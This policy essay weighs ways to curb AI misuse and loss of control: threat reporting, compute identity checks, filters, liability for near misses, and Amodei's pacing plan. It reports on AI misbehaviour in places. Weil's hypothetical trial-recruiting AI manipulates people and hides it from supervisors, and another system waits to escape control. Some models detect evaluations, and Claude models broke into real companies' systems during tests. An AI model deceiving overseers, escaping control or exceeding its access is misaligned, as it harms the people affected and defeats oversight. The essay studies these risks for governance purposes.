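After Tumbler Ridge, an AI company that fails to report a killer can expect lawsuits and public outrage, while an unnecessary report will usually go unnoticed. The same asymmetry leads banks to file too many suspicious activity reports, but it hasn't yet led AI companies to make many referrals. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, or more than 300 for every referral at the third-quarter rate. American law requires companies to report child abuse images they find, but generally lets them decide whether to report threats of violence.

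British Columbia wants the Canadian government to set a national threshold for reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the people who check the safety systems also profit from the product, and he favours a legal duty to report threats. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes lower thresholds. He warns that harmless users could face police investigations, and that the same duty would logically extend to emails and documents stored online. He would judge OpenAI by whether it followed a sound process, and would first require companies to publish their reporting standards and how many people they report.

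Geist is right that publication should come first, since a legislature can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how many people each one would affect. But numbers alone would not be enough. A regulator could also read a random sample of flagged conversations, including ones the company decided not to report, and ask a panel of police officers and psychologists which deserved a referral. This would catch unwarranted referrals, and it would find cases that staff had missed without waiting for a tragedy to reveal them.

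The police also approach OpenAI on their own initiative. Governments made 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from the 309 that OpenAI reported for the previous six months. Most of these requests begin with a suspect and go through a legal process, so they are closer to an ordinary search than to mass screening. They still create a risk of mission creep, which is a reason to limit how long companies store conversations.

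### Identity checks for buyers of computing power

A group that wanted to avoid the companies' filters could train its own model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies adopt the banks' approach. They would verify the identity of any customer buying more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report risky cases to the government. The threshold would be high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and the government would update it regularly.

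This scheme would be much more practical than bank surveillance because it would involve far fewer customers. If 500 customers a year crossed the threshold and each check cost $10,000, the checks would cost $5 million a year, a tiny sum compared with the price of the computing power. An official could get to know every customer. The false positives would mostly be start-ups and foreign universities whose ownership is hard to trace. A cloud company might refuse to serve them to avoid the trouble, much as banks close the accounts of remittance companies.

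The United States began to adopt part of the idea. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have required the companies to verify who their foreign customers were. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. In May 2025 the department instead published guidance that listed warning signs that a customer might be training models for Chinese military or weapons programmes, but did not create a general system of identity checks.

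Even under a complete scheme, a customer could stay below the threshold by splitting a training run among several companies, as money launderers do with cash deposits, though this is technically awkward. A fixed threshold would also miss a larger number of dangerous models every year, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power.

The most serious limitation of customer checks is that misusing an existing model takes very little computing power. Someone who downloads a capable model can remove its safeguards for a small fraction of its training cost. The checks are therefore more useful against governments and large organisations than against the lone attacker Bostrom worries about. They also let the state see who is training powerful models, which matters for controlling the models themselves.

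### Filters for viruses, attacks with guns

The strictest filters cover weapons that could kill thousands. When Anthropic introduced its toughest protections in May 2025, it limited them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Critics object that this neglects the attacks people actually commit. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT to look up information on explosives. That May a bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and federal investigators found that the bomber had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. Both attackers died, and the explosions injured several bystanders.

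One defence of the current priorities is that filters can do little about conventional weapons. After the Las Vegas case, OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet. Millions of hunters, farmers and novelists also ask harmless questions about guns and explosives, so a strict filter on these topics would block far more legitimate questions than one on pathogens.

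The other defence is the size of the harm. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. A pathogen filter that removes 1% of that risk saves an average of 100 lives a year. If AI also contributes to 20 conventional attacks a year, with an average of five deaths each, a second filter that prevents a tenth of them saves ten lives a year. But if the yearly chance of the pandemic is only 1 in 100,000, the pathogen filter saves one life a year, and the second filter should take priority. The estimate for conventional attacks can improve as cases accumulate, but the chance of the pandemic is a guess.

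A company can work to prevent both catastrophic misuse and conventional attacks, and OpenAI has started to do more about the latter. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that these limits apply whatever a user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence and temporarily pause the account after several such chats. Historians of terrorism will have to find these details elsewhere, and a person who needs to talk about violent thoughts may find the conversation cut off. These burdens are modest compared with a police visit, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people they will affect.

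### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that restricting access to AI can work for long, mainly because models lack context. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, because the words may be identical. The email provider is better placed to recognise fraud, since it can see that the same message went to 10,000 strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as at email providers.

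They also argue that restrictions work only if every developer able to build a dangerous model cooperates, and that group grows as the technology gets cheaper. Trying to keep it small would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. Wide access would help defenders, who can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Broadly defined, resilience includes patching software faster and, against biological threats, monitoring sewage for new diseases, improving ventilation and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

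Most of these measures treat nobody as a suspect and would be useful even if the feared attack never came. Cleaner air, for example, also reduces ordinary flu. The case for them is very strong for threats like phishing, where attacks are frequent, each does limited damage, and defenders learn from every one.

The strongest reply is that resilience takes time to build, and a single biological attack could do enormous damage before defenses are ready. A company can install a software patch in hours, but regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused at least 3 million deaths in 2020. An engineered virus might spread faster or kill a larger share of those infected. The argument about context is also weaker here, because very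 few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus more deadly.

Restricting access can give society time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) accepts that dangerous abilities will eventually spread, but calls the period between their first appearance and their wide availability an "adaptation buffer" in which it can build defences.

Restricting access to dangerous AI helps less if it also delays the people building defences. Suppose society needs five years to build good defences against engineered viruses, and once attackers have the necessary AI, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year until the defences are ready. Without restrictions, attackers have the AI from the start, and the total risk is about 5%. Restrictions that keep it from them for two years reduce the risk to about 3%. But if the restrictions also delay the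 scientists working on the defences by a year, the risk is about 4%, and with a two-year delay it is about 5%, the same as without restrictions.

Restrictions on the most dangerous biological knowledge are worth having as long as they slow attackers more than defenders. Wrongly refusing a vaccine researcher does much more harm than wrongly refusing a curious student, even though each counts as one false positive. Identity checks can reduce the harm to researchers if they are quick and available to small laboratories. A company could measure this directly by recording how long it takes to approve a legitimate researcher.

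## Preventing loss of control of AI

Filters on users don't protect against an AI system that does harm nobody asked for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that recruits people for a clinical trial. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors, and some participants suffer terrible side effects. The drug company can still switch this system off, but it couldn't do so in a loss of control, when the system might also be running far more than a drug trial.

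### Why punishment works badly here

Fear of prison may deter a burglar, but an AI system has no money or liberty to lose, and nobody has shown that a threat of deletion would reliably restrain one. Developers can retrain a system that has misbehaved, but only while its operators can still stop it, and retraining is closer to repair than to punishment.

A court can punish the developer, which does have money to lose. But the worst cases don't meet Shavell's condition that whoever causes the harm must be able to pay for it. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a million deaths would count as $10 trillion of harm. A developer worth $500 billion would be bankrupt after paying a twentieth of that. Beyond that point, as Weil notes, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

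American law is also lenient about smaller harms. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil compares this to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands.

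### Damages for near misses

Weil would make AI developers strictly liable, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already are. Developers would pay for the harm their systems do even if they had taken every usual precaution. He argues that best practice may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Developers also know more about their systems than regulators do, so he would rather make them pay for harm than tell them which precautions to take.

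Weil adds punitive damages for near misses because some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for. Damages for the injuries in the clinical trial might come to $20 million, but the system also showed that it would deceive people to reach its goal. A more powerful system with the same tendency could do vastly more harm. The court would estimate that risk and increase the damages to reflect it. This combines features of punishment and prevention, because the court waits for a proven harm but bases much of the payment on what might have happened.

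Courts can make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe by adding to the damages for near misses, but only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a developer and its insurers can pay at most $100 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court can add $10 billion to the damages for each one, and on average developers pay for the whole risk. If there are only ten, the court would have to add $1 trillion each time, which no developer could pay.

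Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance. According to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil, the required amount would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer that may have to pay for damage has good reason to inspect the developer and charge more for careless practices. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. He recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer owned jointly by the main developers. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, though it did not fund the research.

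Governments can cover losses that private insurers can't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying the American system for insuring nuclear power, where ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is the last resort. Weil rejects this model for AI because it caps what companies pay. Victims can still be compensated under a cap, but a developer has less reason to prevent the largest accidents.

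*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The developer pays before any harm occurs, so it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt. But the fee is hard to set. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would justify a fee of $10 billion, but 1 in 100,000 would justify only $100 million. With no past catastrophes to go by, honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

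### When there is no warning

Trout objects that Weil's punitive damages would be a new and possibly unconstitutional use of the law, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the larger risk inconsistently, and that developers might find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to make their systems safer. The objection about inconsistent estimates also applies to Trout's own fee, though a regular survey of experts would probably be more consistent than a series of juries.

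A more serious problem is that a developer could prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. It might train its systems not to deceive patients in clinical trials without fixing whatever caused the deception. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk, which courts would have to estimate as well.

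Some systems might give no warning. Weil describes one that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. If such systems are likely, he thinks a regulator may need to approve models in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that developers will still do too little safety research, because their competitors can use the results for free. Some may move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that build or use AI are hard to deter with lawsuits. Even so, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with three scholars who see liability mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. He makes a good case for charging developers for ordinary accidents and near misses, but judging by his own figures, liability seems weakest against a sudden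 catastrophe, where prevention matters most.

### How the threat differs from terrorism

Prevention should be easier here than in counterterrorism in one respect, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. Suppose they finish 50 such models a year, and one is dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag about five safe models a year, and its precision would be about 14%. A test with the same error rates would be useless for finding terrorists in a whole population, where even the much more accurate test for plotters described earlier had a precision of 1%. With so few models flagged, evaluators could also spend months on each one.

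Preventing loss of control of AI means investigating software rather than citizens. Evaluators can copy a model, run it thousands of times in different situations and study its internal workings without detaining anyone. Some surveillance of people remains, because AI agents work with customers' messages and files, which anyone who checks the agents' work may also see.

In other respects, loss of control of AI is harder to prevent than terrorism. Counterterrorism agencies had too few attacks to learn from, whereas no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe by escaping control. By the 3/n rule, five years without such a catastrophe are compatible with a rate as high as 0.6 a year. Even this loose limit assumes that the risk is constant, which may not hold as developers build more capable models.

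Models may also recognise tests. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without dangerous behaviour would normally put the rate of such behaviour below 0.1%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide any evidence, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognises every test, the evaluators learn nothing about how it will behave in real use.

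### The laws so far

California and New York mainly require the largest developers to explain what they are doing about catastrophic risks. The European Union goes further:

| Measure | Status | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
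| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | The European Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market |

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a text much closer to California's.

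California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion brings in every half hour or less, but the EU can fine the same company 3% of its revenue, or $600 million. The state laws are therefore more useful for getting information than for deterring a company determined to take a risk.

Developers can also do dangerous things before they release a model. OpenAI has called for changes to SB 53 that would require companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. The leading companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws or real enforcement by early December.

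### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a federal law that would go much further than the state laws. It would be based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, and the evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

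The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. If this happened without human involvement, a fault could pass through several generations before anyone noticed. Amodei therefore proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks the company is slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when it ought to stop.

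The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of such waits. In its model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months (Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid improvement, it would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

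Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he would pause research soon and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first and people would lose AI's benefits. Both think the pace is dangerous, but they disagree, mainly about how long safety research needs, which no past case can settle.

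### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Sacks has a point about fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $5 million couldn't comply at all. VandeHei and Allen report safety advocates' reply that small models are risky too, especially ones that users can download and modify. This is true, but it partly supports Sacks's argument, because extending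 the rules to small models would place the burden on small companies.

Exempting smaller developers is a better answer. California's main duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier models. Training such a model already costs so much that compliance would add little to the cost of entry. But leading developers could still shape the rules to their own advantage. A waiting period only for models that advanced the frontier would slow the leader most, while one for every large model could help the leader stay ahead.

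Sacks's own solution is liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an approval process or for an exemption from competition law so they could "form a cartel". He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. But competition law may forbid such an agreement between rivals, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. A waiting period set by law would avoid both problems.

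From 9 December 2026, EU product liability will cover standalone software, so people injured by a defect won't have to prove negligence. That should make developers more careful about ordinary defects, but it doesn't help against a disaster that bankrupts them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that new regulation should not weaken liability and that neither is enough by itself. But Amodei would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is much milder than what Weil proposes.

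Sacks doubts that the danger is as great as Amodei believes. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, instead distrusts Amodei because he thinks the industry can't restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators inside Anthropic to banking regulators, but Karpf objects that banks listen to regulators because the government can penalise them. If Karpf is right about the industry's motives, the remedy is a law with serious penalties, written by people who don't work for the companies.

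### When a safe model has to wait

A false positive here is a safe model that the government delays. Amodei's waiting period would cost a company little revenue at first, because it could still sell the new model. Blocking a release would cost much more. If a model would have earned $30 billion a year, a two-month block would cost the company about $5 billion, and customers would lose the benefit of using the model during that time.

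Many of the people harmed by a wait would never know it. If AI research were going to save 100,000 lives a year, a wait that delayed those benefits by two months would result in about 17,000 deaths that the research would have prevented. These people would resemble the patients in Sunstein's example who die while a regulator holds back a new drug. The wait would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 500,000, but nobody can measure a change that small. The wait could even increase the risk if it allowed a less careful developer to take the lead.

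Still, a wrongful delay to a model is easier to correct than a person's wrongful detention. The developer knows about the delay, can pay for good lawyers and can ask for more tests, and a waiting period ends on a known date. The official's incentives are a greater worry. Many people would blame him for a disaster but few for an unnecessary block, so he has the same reason to block doubtful models that a bank has to report doubtful payments. One remedy is to require the agency to publish how many models it blocked and what later tests found.

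### Other uses for a safety veto

Any government would find a power to block AI models useful for purposes other than safety. Chatbots influence what people read and believe, so an administration could delay one whose answers it disliked and cite safety as the reason. It could also favour a company whose owners supported it, or demand unrelated concessions in return for approval. Established developers would have a reason to tell the agency that a rival's model needed more tests. No country has used a safety veto on frontier models for long enough to show how likely any of this is, but the history of counterterrorism powers gives good reason to expect that a veto would be put to new uses.

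Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is immature. That makes a loose standard such as "unacceptable risk" particularly easy to interpret too broadly. A legislature could reduce this danger by listing the harms that justify a block, making the agency give its reasons to a court, and ending each block after a few months unless the agency renews it with new evidence. A sunset clause could also apply to the power itself. Judges could read any evidence too dangerous to publish.

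### Six weeks, or two to three days

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

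Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. The company can keep improving its methods during the delay and use them when the run begins. The delay may therefore be a real commercial sacrifice and still make very little difference to when the danger arrives.

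The harm averted by a postponement depends on what people do with the extra time, so even a correct estimate of the postponement's length would not measure it. If another year of safety work would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, two and a half days would cut it by about 1 in 15,000. For a catastrophe that cost $500 trillion, the figure used earlier for halving world output for ten years, that would be worth around $34 billion. But both percentages are invented, and changing either would greatly change the result.

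Anthropic also used the delay in ways that the estimate leaves out. Constantin reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. These changes might matter more than the two or three days, but they are hard to credit to the delay because the company could have made them without it. The number of issues fixed is also a weak measure of success, like a count of arrests, because most may have been trivial and a few critical.

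OpenAI also slowed down, pausing reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that uses feedback) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and putting its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. If several leading companies delay at once, each loses less ground to the others, and the danger may arrive later than if only one waited.

### Tests that reached real companies

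Amodei's plan would require more testing, but testing has already done harm. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

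Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The testers made the first mistake, but the models' behaviour made it worse. The models behaved badly because they mistook the real world for a test, which is the reverse of evaluators' usual worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

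Other developers had similar accidents. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models during tests. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He adds that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had had access for months to what was in effect a shared message board.

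These incidents show that dangerous tests need their own precautions, such as having a second team check that the test computers can't reach the internet. They aren't a reason to test less, because a model that breaks into companies during a test might do the same when working for a customer. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part, so developers should at least pay for the damage. Under Weil's scheme, a court could add punitive damages for what might have happened. But a company that expected to pay for every near miss it disclosed would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the law would also need a duty to report near misses and a larger penalty for hiding them.
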